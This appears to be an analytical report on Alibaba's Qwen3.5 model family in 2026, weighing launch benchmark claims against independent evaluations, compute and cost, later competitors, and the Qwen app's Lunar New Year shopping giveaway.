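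*Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports a higher count of 28 wins over all three closed models in 44 vision tests, but this is an overcount. Ten of the tests have no score for at least one closed model, and even if every missing score counted as a win for Qwen3.5, the total would be 24. The article correctly says that the flagship generally did not beat all three on language tasks.

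The vision results still support the word "rivaling" better than the text results do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that Qwen3.5 surpassed Opus 4.5 on multimodal tasks, and Qwen3.5 did score higher on all but one of the 34 tests. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were much closer to Qwen3.5's.

### What the footnotes change

The flagship scored either 69.0 or 78.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, depending on how the software around it handled accumulated search results. An agent that searches the web soon collects more text than it can hold, so some of it has to be removed. For the lower score, the Qwen team removed earlier search results once their total length reached a set limit. For the higher score, the team used a "discard-all" strategy, which clears the accumulated results and lets the agent continue.

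That change raised Qwen3.5's score from 69.0 to 78.6, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst of the three closed models (67.8 and 59.2). Qwen3.5 comes first either way, but it leads Opus 4.5 by 1.2 points with the lower score and 10.8 with the higher. The Qwen team did not say how the closed models managed their context, so it is hard to know which lead is fair. The higher score is the right one to compare with the 74.9 scored by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because both models used the same strategy. Using the higher score would also raise Qwen3.5's average over the 40 language tests to 71.8, level with Opus 4.5.

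Some of the vision scores also depend on tools in a similar way. On BabyVision, Qwen3.5 scored 52.3 when it could write and run programs and 43.3 when it could not. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7, so without the tool Qwen3.5 would have 16 first places instead of 17. On V\*, another vision test, Qwen3.5 led with or without the tool.

Not every choice favoured Alibaba. The Qwen team published its own corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, and its model still came last of the four on that edition. For one part of TAU2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the team applied Anthropic's proposed corrections to every model's results.

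SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most quoted coding tests, measures whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Qwen3.5 scored 76.4, behind GPT-5.2 (80.0) and Opus 4.5 (80.9) and just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (76.2). According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A difference of a few points may therefore come from memory, or from fixes that happen to take the form the tests expect. This makes Qwen3.5's narrow lead over Gemini and its losses to the other two weaker evidence of how the models compare at coding.

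In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, one of the five benchmarks the flagship won, from its index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. This is less of a problem for the February result, because scores in Alibaba's table ranged from 58.0 to 76.5.

### Artificial Analysis: 45 points

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis published its own test of the flagship. Qwen3.5 scored 45, third among open-weight models behind Kimi K2.5 (47) and GLM-5 (50), from the Chinese company Z.ai.

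The Decoder reported the closed models' scores from the January launch of the same version of the index, 4.0, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives their scores from February.

| Model | Weights | Score on version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 51 (50 in January) |
| GLM-5 | Open | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 47 |
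| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, the previous open Qwen model | Open | 29 |

The flagship thus scored slightly below all three closed models in Alibaba's comparison. It had gained 16 points over its predecessor, several times the remaining gap. GLM-5, an open-weight model from another company, had already drawn level with those three models five days before Qwen3.5 came out. That is a bigger problem for Alibaba's position among open-weight developers than for its claim that the flagship was comparable to leading closed models.

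Alibaba and Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 differently. In Alibaba's launch post, Qwen3.5 scored higher than Kimi on 26 of the 38 language tests that allow a comparison, but Artificial Analysis put Kimi two points ahead. Both sets of scores could be right. Fourteen of Qwen3.5's 26 wins were in tool use and multilingual tasks, where it won every test, and a tester who chose fewer tests of those kinds would get a different order. This is a good reason not to treat the number of wins in a developer's table as a general ranking.

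The gap was wider on practical work. Artificial Analysis runs a test called GDPval-AA, in which models carry out office tasks such as preparing presentations and analyses. It compares their work in pairs and converts the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Qwen3.5 had a rating of 1,221, against 860 for its predecessor. On the usual Elo scale, Qwen3.5 would win almost nine out of ten comparisons between the two. But Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) gives GLM-5 a rating of 1,412, behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. With that rating, GLM-5 would beat Qwen3.5 in about three comparisons out of four.

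### The 88 per cent hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also reported a hallucination rate of 88 per cent for Qwen3.5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as how often a model answers when it should have refused or admitted that it did not know, so the figure does not mean that 88 per cent of all the model's answers were invented.

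Qwen3.5 answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 88 per cent of the rest, or about 62 per cent of all the questions, and declined the remaining 8 per cent or so. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives −32, the score that Artificial Analysis reported for this test. Kimi K2.5 scored −11 and GLM-5 scored −1.

The previous open Qwen model had scored −48, with 22 per cent of its answers correct and a hallucination rate of 90 per cent. The new model therefore answered more questions correctly, but it was hardly any better at declining to answer when it did not have the right answer. For people who use it without web search, this is probably a more serious weakness than scoring a few points lower on a mathematics test, because they cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a right one just by reading it.

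A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is knowledgeable. GLM-5 reached its much better score mainly by declining more often. Qwen3.7-Max, a later Alibaba model, had a rate of only 23 per cent, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

### Epoch AI: 13th of 158

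A second independent assessment rated Qwen3.5 somewhat more favorably against other open models. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted version a score of 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The research group ranked it 13th of the 158 models it was tracking at the time of release. GLM-5 has the same score, whereas the two models were five points apart on Artificial Analysis's index.

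Ranking 13th of 158 is a strong result, though many of the 158 models were old or small. A more useful comparison is GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released on 17 March, a month after Qwen3.5, as a smaller alternative to its main model. Epoch AI scores it at about 149, with a margin of error of several points. On this index, Alibaba's largest open model was about as capable as the next small model from a leading closed developer.

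Epoch AI's results on individual tests are more uneven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it measured 85 per cent for the hosted version, while the Qwen team reported 88.4 for the flagship. The difference could easily come from the prompt or from chance, so Alibaba's figure seems roughly right. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the hosted version got 25 per cent, while an open-weight Alibaba model from July 2025 got 40. This conflicts with Artificial Analysis's finding that factual accuracy had improved between generations.

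The most lopsided result was on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business over a long period and is scored on the money it has at the end. Qwen3.5-Plus finished with $1 and GLM-5 with $4,432. Alibaba presented the model as a foundation for agents that carry out long tasks, and this result is evidence that it could still do badly on one. However, one simulation cannot establish how good a model is as an agent, and Qwen3.5 did well on several of Alibaba's shorter agent tests.

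### The models missing from the comparison

The three closed models rivalling Alibaba's all dated from late 2025, and two already had successors. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised programming model. When Artificial Analysis tested GLM-5 on 11 February, Opus 4.6 already led its index. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Opus 4.6 ranked first in office work, command-line coding and physics research problems. The outlet expected GPT-5.3-Codex to overtake it in coding once Artificial Analysis had finished testing OpenAI's model.

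Alibaba may have had innocent reasons for leaving them out. Running a new model on more than 80 tests takes time, and OpenAI had not yet offered GPT-5.3-Codex through an API, which Alibaba would have needed for its usual testing. Opus 4.6, however, was available through an API. Whatever the reason, the omission made Alibaba's claim look stronger, because Qwen3.5 already trailed Opus 4.5 on coding and agent tasks, and Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at both.

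GLM-5 was missing too, although Kimi K2.5 was in the table. Arise News and Baptista both wrote that Alibaba had compared the model only with its own predecessor and American rivals, but this is not true of the launch post or the model card. Chinese companies were competing intensely that month. ByteDance had released Doubao 2.0 two days before Qwen3.5, and MiniMax had released M2.5. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 had taken first place among Chinese models on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. DeepSeek, whose success had set off a global fall in technology shares in 2025, was expected to release a large model within days.

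Other open-weight models soon overtook Qwen3.5. By 30 April, the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, had reached 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, then still on version 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The two open models were nine points above Qwen3.5, which had launched only ten weeks earlier.

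### The case for Alibaba's claim

The scores so far don't account for what each model costs to run or who controls it. Alibaba's claim looks considerably better if we consider both.

Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.5, 37 billion for DeepSeek V3.2 and 40 billion for GLM-5. Artificial Analysis found that no other model of Qwen3.5's active size was more capable. GLM-5 scored five points higher, but it uses more than twice as much arithmetic per token, and its full-precision files take up about 1,490 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as Qwen3.5's. The closed models can't be compared this way because their parameter counts are not public.

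Qwen3.5's output on Artificial Analysis's tests cost less than a quarter as much as Opus 4.6's. Qwen3.5 wrote about 86 million tokens, which cost about $310 at the price Artificial Analysis used, $3.60 per million. Opus 4.6 wrote fewer tokens, about 58 million, but Anthropic charged $25 per million, so its output cost about $1,450. A customer with a large volume of routine work might reasonably give up eight points on the index for that saving, but someone who needs a difficult program to work the first time might not.

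Qwen3.5's permissive licence has a practical benefit that benchmark scores don't measure. A bank or hospital that is not allowed to send its records to another company's servers cannot use Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, but it can run Qwen3.5 on its own machines and adapt it. VentureBeat made this its main argument, writing that a model companies can own "can now trade blows with the models you have to rent". The argument is strong against closed models but weaker against GLM-5, which Z.ai had released under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

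But GLM-5 could process only text. Qwen3.5 could also process images and video, and among open models with that ability, only Kimi K2.5 scored higher on the index. The index gives little weight to this ability. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns in the notes to his online gallery of model designs that even the index's current version consists mainly of English text tasks and does not fully measure multimodal or multilingual ability (Raschka, 2026). Vision was Qwen3.5's strongest area in Alibaba's results, so the index probably understates how useful the model was to people who work with documents and pictures.

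### Where the model ranks late in 2026

By the autumn the flagship was far behind the best models. On version 4.3.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 51 and Qwen3.5 a score of 21. Qwen3.5's score of 45 in February came from an easier set of tests. Epoch AI, on its separate index, now ranks the hosted version 83rd of 242 models, tied with seven others. Qwen3.5 is still cheaper to use, at $0.47 per task on version 4.3.2, while Opus 5 costs $1.10 even at its lowest effort setting.

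## The Qwen3.5 Small models and their "intelligence density"

Alibaba had a clearer lead in small models than in large ones. On 2 March 2026, two weeks after the flagship, the Qwen team released four dense models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. In independent tests, the 9B scored about twice as high as the best model under 10 billion parameters from another developer. Elon Musk praised the models' "intelligence density", an informal term for a model's capability relative to its number of parameters. The phrase fits their reasoning and handling of images, but not their factual knowledge. The models also wrote so much before answering that the 9B probably needed more computation than the flagship to complete the same tests.

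### Four models for laptops and phones

The Small models have the flagship's pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer, but no experts. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026), a study that adapted all four models, lists 32 layers for the 9B and 4B and 24 for the other two. VentureBeat incorrectly wrote that the small models use a sparse mixture of experts and activate only the necessary parts of the network. The mistake probably comes from Qwen's model card for the 9B, whose highlights describe the whole Qwen3.5 family. The technical details further down the card describe a dense model.

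All four models accept images as well as text and can process up to 262,144 tokens at a time. They also share the flagship's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. In the 0.8B, the table that converts tokens to numbers uses a third of the language model's parameters, leaving half a billion for everything else.

Alibaba released the weights at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the 9B needs roughly 6 gigabytes of memory, the 4B roughly 3, and the 2B and 0.8B less than 2 each, according to Artificial Analysis. It considered all four suitable for consumer hardware, including laptops and smartphones. Alibaba had published 4-bit versions of the larger Qwen3.5 models but not of these smaller ones, so users had to compress them themselves or find someone else's version. One developer said in VentureBeat that he could run them on an M1 MacBook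 Air, and another reported that they worked in a web browser.

Those memory figures leave out the KV cache. Based on the head counts on the model card, the 9B's cache takes 32,768 bytes per token, or about 8.6 gigabytes at full length, which is more than the compressed weights. Qwen advises users to allow at least 128,000 tokens to leave room for reasoning, which takes over 4 gigabytes. A computer with 8 gigabytes can therefore load the 9B but can't run it with the context Qwen recommends.

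The three medium models released on 24 February (122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B) fill the gap between the 9B and the flagship. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the 27B and the 122B-A10B both scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the flagship, and the 35B-A3B scored 37. On Qwen's own model card, the 122B-A10B beat the 27B on 23 of 37 language tests, usually by a small margin. The 27B seems more remarkable, because it fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor without compression. Alibaba also offered a hosted model, Qwen3.5-Flash, which The Decoder said had built-in tools and a context of a million tokens.

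### Elon Musk's comment

Musk wrote in reply to a Qwen post on X that the small models had "impressive intelligence density". Lin answered "thx elon!", according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk praises Qianwen's new model intelligent density* (2026), published on 3 March. About a day later, Lin announced that he was stepping down.

Musk's comment is very weak evidence about the models. He gave no test results, did not mention having used the models, and was responding to their developer's own announcement within about a day of the release. He runs a competing AI company, xAI, and had no obvious commercial reason to flatter Alibaba, which makes his praise more likely to be sincere. But even sincere praise adds no evidence beyond the benchmark chart he was reacting to.

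The comment is better evidence that the release had attracted attention outside China. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026) treated the comment as the main news. It also linked the models to the AI glasses that Alibaba had opened for pre-order the same day, but did not report that the glasses ran any of the four models.

### Did the 9B beat gpt-oss-120b?

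The most widely repeated claim about the release was that the 9B beat gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. VentureBeat put this in its headline and called OpenAI's model "13.5x larger". It also said the evidence came from "third-party benchmarks". Other organisations created the tests, but Alibaba published the scores.

Qwen's card has scores for both models on 22 language tests:

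| Kind of test | Number of tests | 9B scored higher | 9B average | gpt-oss-120b average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | 5 | 5 | 80.3 | 76.5 |
| Instruction following | 3 | 2 | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| Long texts | 2 | 2 | 59.1 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics contests and programming problems | 4 | 0 | 65.2 | 76.1 |
| Multilingual tasks | 8 | 5 | 73.2 | 71.8 |
| All | 22 | 14 | 71.7 | 71.0 |

The 9B narrowly won on GPQA Diamond, 81.7 to 80.1, a difference of about three of the test's 198 questions. The 9B's lead was much larger on the two long-text tests, at 63.0 to 50.7 and 55.2 to 48.2.

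The 9B lost badly to the larger model at programming, scoring 65.6 to 82.7 on LiveCodeBench. On the February 2025 problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, it scored 83.2 against the larger model's 90.0. VentureBeat cited the 83.2 as a sign of "mathematical prowess" but left out the larger model's score. Wallstreetcn named IFBench as a test on which the 9B matched or beat the larger model, but the card shows the 9B behind, 64.5 to 69.0.

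The overall averages are less than a point apart, and most of that gap comes from C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese on which the 9B led by 12 points. Without C-Eval, the averages are 70.9 and 70.8. So the card supports the claim that the 9B matched gpt-oss-120b overall, with different strengths, but not that it was generally better. The 4B showed the same pattern against the smaller gpt-oss-20b, winning on the same 14 tests and losing on the same eight.

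The card also omits SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software faults, though the card for the medium models includes it and gives gpt-oss-120b 62.0. *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, from the developers of a later rival, gives Qwen3.5-9B 50.8. The two teams may have used different setups, but gpt-oss-120b's lead is consistent with the other programming results.

Artificial Analysis's results also point to a near tie. Two directory pages that republish them, *Qwen Models* and *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*, list index scores of 32.4 for the 9B and 33.3 for gpt-oss-120b, presumably on the same version of the index. On the harder version 4.3.2, the scores are 11 and 12, according to Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B* and *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*.

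A tie would still be impressive by total parameters, since OpenAI's model has 13 times as many as the 9B, but OpenAI's model uses fewer parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) reports that it is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are active for each token. The 9B is dense, so it uses all its parameters and does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token.

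| What one counts | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 9 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Size of the weights as released | About 18 GB | 60.8 GB |
| Size of the weights at about 4 bits | About 6 GB | 60.8 GB |

The ratio is also smaller in memory than in parameters, since OpenAI released its model already compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. The 9B has a real advantage on an ordinary laptop, because gpt-oss-120b doesn't fit in memory. A company that runs models on servers may prefer gpt-oss-120b, which cost $0.11 per task on version 4.3.2 of the index, compared with $0.21 for the 9B.

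A better argument for the 9B is that it can process images, while gpt-oss-120b handles only text. On Qwen's model card, the 9B beat two small closed models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 35 of the 36 vision tests for which all three have scores. Artificial Analysis ran one of these tests itself, MMMU-Pro, which combines pictures with questions from university subjects. It measured 69.2 per cent for the 9B and 65.4 for the 4B, each within a point of Alibaba's figure.

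### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis published its tests of the four models on 5 March. With reasoning turned on, the Intelligence Index scores were 32 for the 9B, 27 for the 4B, 16 for the 2B and 9 for the 0.8B. The nearest competitors under 10 billion parameters were Falcon-H1R-7B with 16 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 with 15. The 4B scored far higher than these models, which are about twice its size, and the 2B matched Falcon-H1R-7B.

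The larger models improved more over Qwen's previous generation. The 9B scored 15 points higher than Qwen3 VL 8B, while the 4B gained nine points over its predecessor, the 2B about three, and the 0.8B two and a half. If Alibaba had found a general way to put more capability into each parameter, one might have expected the smallest models to improve more, although they may have too little capacity for most of the tests.

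Xue and colleagues compared the 2B with Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost the same size excluding the token tables, on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The older model did better on all seven. This suggests that the newer model's advantage at this size isn't general, though it doesn't necessarily contradict Artificial Analysis, whose scores are for the reasoning mode and cover other kinds of tasks.

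Factual knowledge hardly improved. The 4B answered 12.8 per cent of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for its predecessor, although the 4B's index score had risen by half. The 9B reached 14.7 per cent. Both new models still usually guessed when they lacked the answer, with hallucination rates of 80 per cent for the 4B and 82 per cent for the 9B.

These rates are lower than the flagship's, but the small models are not more reliable, because they answer many fewer questions correctly. The 9B answered about 70 per cent of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 62 per cent for the flagship.

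A plausible explanation is that a model can learn a method of reasoning once and apply it to many problems, but has to store each fact separately. Artificial Analysis says smaller models are known to have weaker factual recall, and reports that even the 27B, which nearly matches the flagship on the index, scores lower on AA-Omniscience (−42 against −30). Connecting the small models to a search tool would help with factual questions.

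### Capability per parameter and per computation

To judge "intelligence density", it makes more sense to compare models of similar size than to divide each model's score by its number of parameters. Dividing would rank the 0.8B, the weakest model, highest, because it gets about 11 index points per billion parameters, while the 9B gets fewer than four and the flagship about a tenth of a point. Among models of similar size, the 9B and 4B were clearly the best when they came out.

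Even this comparison accounts only for parameters. Alibaba's slogan for the release was "more intelligence, less compute", as Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 4)* (2026) reported, but compute also depends on how many tokens a model generates. The Small models each used between 230 and 390 million output tokens to complete the index, while the flagship used 86 million.

For each token it writes, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That gives a rough estimate of the computation for a whole set of tests:

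computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × output tokens

The 9B used about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations (2 × 9 billion × 260 million), and the flagship used about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ (2 × 17 billion × 86 million). The 9B therefore used about 60 per cent more computation than the flagship and scored 13 points lower. To use the same amount of computation as the flagship, it would have had to finish in about 162 million tokens.

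The same estimate is possible for most of the family:

| Model (reasoning on) | Active parameters (billions) | Output tokens (millions) | Computation (10¹⁸ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397B-A17B | 17 | 86 | 2.9 | 45 |
| 27B | 27 | 98 | 5.3 | 42 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 100 | 0.6 | 37 |
| 9B | 9 | 260 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 4B | 4 | 240 | 1.9 | 27 |
| 2B | 2 | 390 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.8B | 0.8 | 230 | 0.4 | 9 |

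The 35B-A3B has the most capability per unit of computation of any model in the table. It scored five points more than the 9B with about an eighth of the computation, but it needs roughly four times as much memory. The 4B also looks better than the 9B on this measure, since it scored five points less but used less than half of the computation.

Artificial Analysis found that the 27B without reasoning scored 37 and used 25 million tokens, which comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 9B with reasoning scored 32 and used more than three times as many operations. The 9B's apparent density thus comes partly from working through problems at length, which can make up for some of a small model's size.

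Some of the extra text may also be useless repetition. In its model card, Qwen advises users to adjust the presence penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens, "to reduce endless repetitions". The 2B used the most tokens of the four but scored only 16, which would make sense if it often repeated itself. Artificial Analysis did not publish a breakdown that could confirm this.

The estimate leaves out the text a model reads, which can exceed what it writes when an agent works through long documents, and the extra computation full attention requires as a text grows. It includes the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers, although the model only looks up entries there. Without that table, the 9B's computation is about 1.5 times the flagship's instead of 1.6. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the flagship's server and the data its processors have to exchange for every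 token. A laptop owner can run the 9B for little more than the cost of electricity.

So the estimate matters mainly to people who could run either model, such as a company with its own servers. Laptop owners can't run the flagship, and for them all those tokens mean a longer wait. Even on commercial servers, the 9B takes a median of about 41 seconds to begin its answer, compared with a median of under five seconds for open-weight models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

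Qwen used many more tokens than Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight family released after the Small models. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, three points below Qwen3.5-27B, but used 39 million tokens instead of 98 million. By the formula above, it needed less than half the computation. Artificial Analysis has a "Compute Proxy" based on the same two quantities, active parameters and tokens, and Gemma 4 was among the best models for its level of computation.

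### What researchers have built on them

The Small models have been convenient for research because they take little compute to run and the same design comes in four sizes. Several of the experiments on Gated DeltaNet described earlier used the 4B or the 9B. Other experiments have altered the models.

Xue and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, turned all four into diffusion language models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often several at once, which can be faster. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers can only process text from left to right, so it seemed poorly suited to this method. The researchers changed only the full-attention layers, letting them use text on both sides of a blank.

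The converted 2B reached a given training loss (a measure of prediction error) with about half as many tokens as a converted Qwen3-1.7B, which has full attention throughout. After training on 50 billion tokens, the converted 9B outscored three diffusion models of similar size on four of seven benchmarks. Those models had been trained on between 322 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens. Some of the converted 9B's knowledge came from Alibaba's original training, so the comparison shows how little training the conversion took, not how much it would take to build such a model from scratch.

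*TokenGate* (Patel, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) added a small component partway through the 2B that scores every token of a long document and passes only the most important ones to the remaining layers. The model began its answer 3.8 times sooner with no loss of accuracy. This saving adds to the one from Gated DeltaNet, because the unmodified model still sends every token through every layer.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) made a more modest attempt in *TinyCeNN-LM*. They replaced three of the six full-attention layers in the 0.8B model with a substitute whose memory use would not grow with the length of the text. The altered model scored 28.5 per cent on 200 questions, compared with 30.0 for the original, but it was unoptimised and ran slightly slower.

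On three of the four question sets, the unaltered 0.8B did about as well as random guessing, including 48 per cent on a test that offers two choices. Each sample had only 50 questions, but a check like this can hardly detect damage to abilities that the model barely had. The 0.8B may be useful for narrow tasks after further training, but it is a poor general assistant.

### The models that overtook them

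The two smallest models lost their lead first. On 26 May, MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, scored 17.9 on the Intelligence Index without using a reasoning mode. Qwen3.5 2B scored 16.3 and the 0.8B scored 10.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). MiniCPM5-1B could process only text, so the Qwen models remained more useful for images.

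By November, several models had passed the Qwen3.5 2B by a wide margin. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* scores it at 177 on the Progress Index, a newer measure. The leader, K2 Horizon 3.7B, has 242. OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-2B has 221, and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, though smaller than Qwen's model, has 216.

The 4B has held up better. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* compared it with the newer MiniCPM5-2B, mostly using OpenBMB's own results. MiniCPM5-2B won on SWE-bench Verified by 46.4 to 33.6, but the 4B won on two other tests of coding agents, all five tests of general knowledge and three of four tests with very long inputs. OpenBMB had every reason to choose tests that flattered its own model, so the 4B's wins are quite convincing.

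The 9B's most direct competitor is K2 Horizon 7B. MBZUAI (2026), an AI university in Abu Dhabi, released it on 3 September with its training data and code, which Alibaba has not published for Qwen3.5. K2 Horizon's developers report that it outscored the 9B with fewer parameters, by 73.3 to 65.7 on the February 2026 HMMT problems and by 70.6 to 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

Alibaba has continued to improve its medium-sized models too. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. In November, it ranked second on the Progress Index among models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, just behind Nanbeige4.3-33B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

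## The Lunar New Year campaign behind the Qwen app's growth

The Qwen app's rapid growth in February 2026 came mostly from a giveaway. On 6 February, ten days before the flagship Qwen3.5 model's release, Alibaba began paying for drinks and other goods that people ordered through the app, from a promised budget of 3 billion yuan ($430 million). QuestMobile estimated that daily users rose from about 17 million to 73.5 million by the following day. Years of work on models probably helped make ordering by chat possible, but Qwen3.5 came out too late to explain the surge.

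### From chatbot to shopping assistant

Alibaba released the app to the public as Tongyi Qianwen in October 2023 and renamed it Tongyi in May 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). The relaunch as Qwen in November 2025 was an update of this app, so it is unclear how many of the 10 million downloads in the first week came from new users. The app still reached the top three of Apple's free chart in China, and Alibaba's shares rose by more than 5 per cent on the day it announced the downloads, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s main AI app debuts strongly in effort to rival ChatGPT* (2025).

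At first the app could write research reports, make slides, help with code and hold voice calls. On 15 January 2026, Alibaba connected it to Taobao, the payment service Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map service Amap. Users could order food and drinks from Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's rapid delivery service, and pay without leaving the conversation. For other Taobao goods, the app recommended products in only some categories, and users went to Taobao to buy them. Alibaba (2026) described a demonstration in which Wu Jia, the head of the consumer group, asked the app for 40 cups of bubble tea. The app placed the order, applied the discounts and paid, and the tea arrived shortly afterwards.

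The app had grown considerably before the giveaway. Even the lowest outside estimate of its monthly users in January was about ten times the figure for the third quarter of 2025.

### How the offer worked

The main gift was a 25-yuan ($3.60) voucher with no minimum purchase, available to anyone who updated the app or invited a new user. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted it, including the chains Heytea and Luckin, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Alibaba also added its Freshippo and Tmall supermarkets and the ticket seller Damai to the app, so people could buy groceries and cinema tickets through it.

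To order a drink, a user typed something like "I want to order a milk tea". The app listed drinks available nearby, and the user picked one and said how they liked it. Alipay customers could pay with one tap, and the app already had their location and delivery address, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). The exchange usually took two or three turns, according to EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026).

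People had to order by chat to spend the voucher, so using it taught them how to do so. Alibaba wanted to "encourage habitual use of AI-driven shopping" (Caixin Global, 2026). The reward for invitations also gave users a reason to share the offer. Tencent soon blocked links to the offer on WeChat, its messaging app, citing rules against rewarding people for sharing. It also restricted links to its own AI giveaway.

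### Too many orders

People placed 5 million orders in the first five hours and 10 million in the first nine. Many users could not open the campaign page, and an Alibaba official told Yicai Global that the company was "urgently adding resources". Delivery drivers queued outside a tea shop in Zhengzhou, and other shops had delays and system crashes.

On 8 February, Alibaba posted on the social network Weibo that the app was overloaded, and it temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. When Reuters reporters tried to buy things through the app the next day, they got several different refusal messages. One began "Everyone’s enthusiasm for experiencing AI shopping is too high!", according to Malay Mail's *Qwen hits capacity* (2026). Alibaba extended the vouchers from 23 to 28 February, and later to 3 March. The failures show that Alibaba had prepared too little capacity, but they don't show that the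 model misunderstood what people wanted.

The interruptions seem to have reduced orders less than one might expect. Wang, writing for Alizila, reported more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February. That averages about 830,000 an hour, compared with 1.1 million an hour in the first nine hours. The app also stayed at number one in Apple's free chart in China for all six days.

### What people bought

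Orders totalled close to 200 million by 23 February. People had placed most of them before the official holiday began on 15 February, although Alibaba Cloud described them as orders placed during the holiday. The average fell from 20 million a day in the first six days to about 7 million a day afterwards, probably in large part because the first round of the giveaway ended on 12 February.

The purchases included 55 million cups of milk tea, 35 million of fruit tea and 11 million of coffee. If every cup were a separate order, drinks would make up about half of the total. People also bought more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs. Flight orders rose by 540 per cent from the previous month, and orders for attraction tickets rose by 2,429 per cent. Alibaba had added travel booking only in the middle of January, which makes these increases less impressive.

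The campaign reached people who are often slow to adopt new technology. Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase in the first six days.

Most customers did not order often. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports that about 140 million people had tried shopping through the app by the end of February. With 200 million orders, that is an average of about 1.4 per person. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told the American broadcaster NPR that he got his milk tea and never used the app again.

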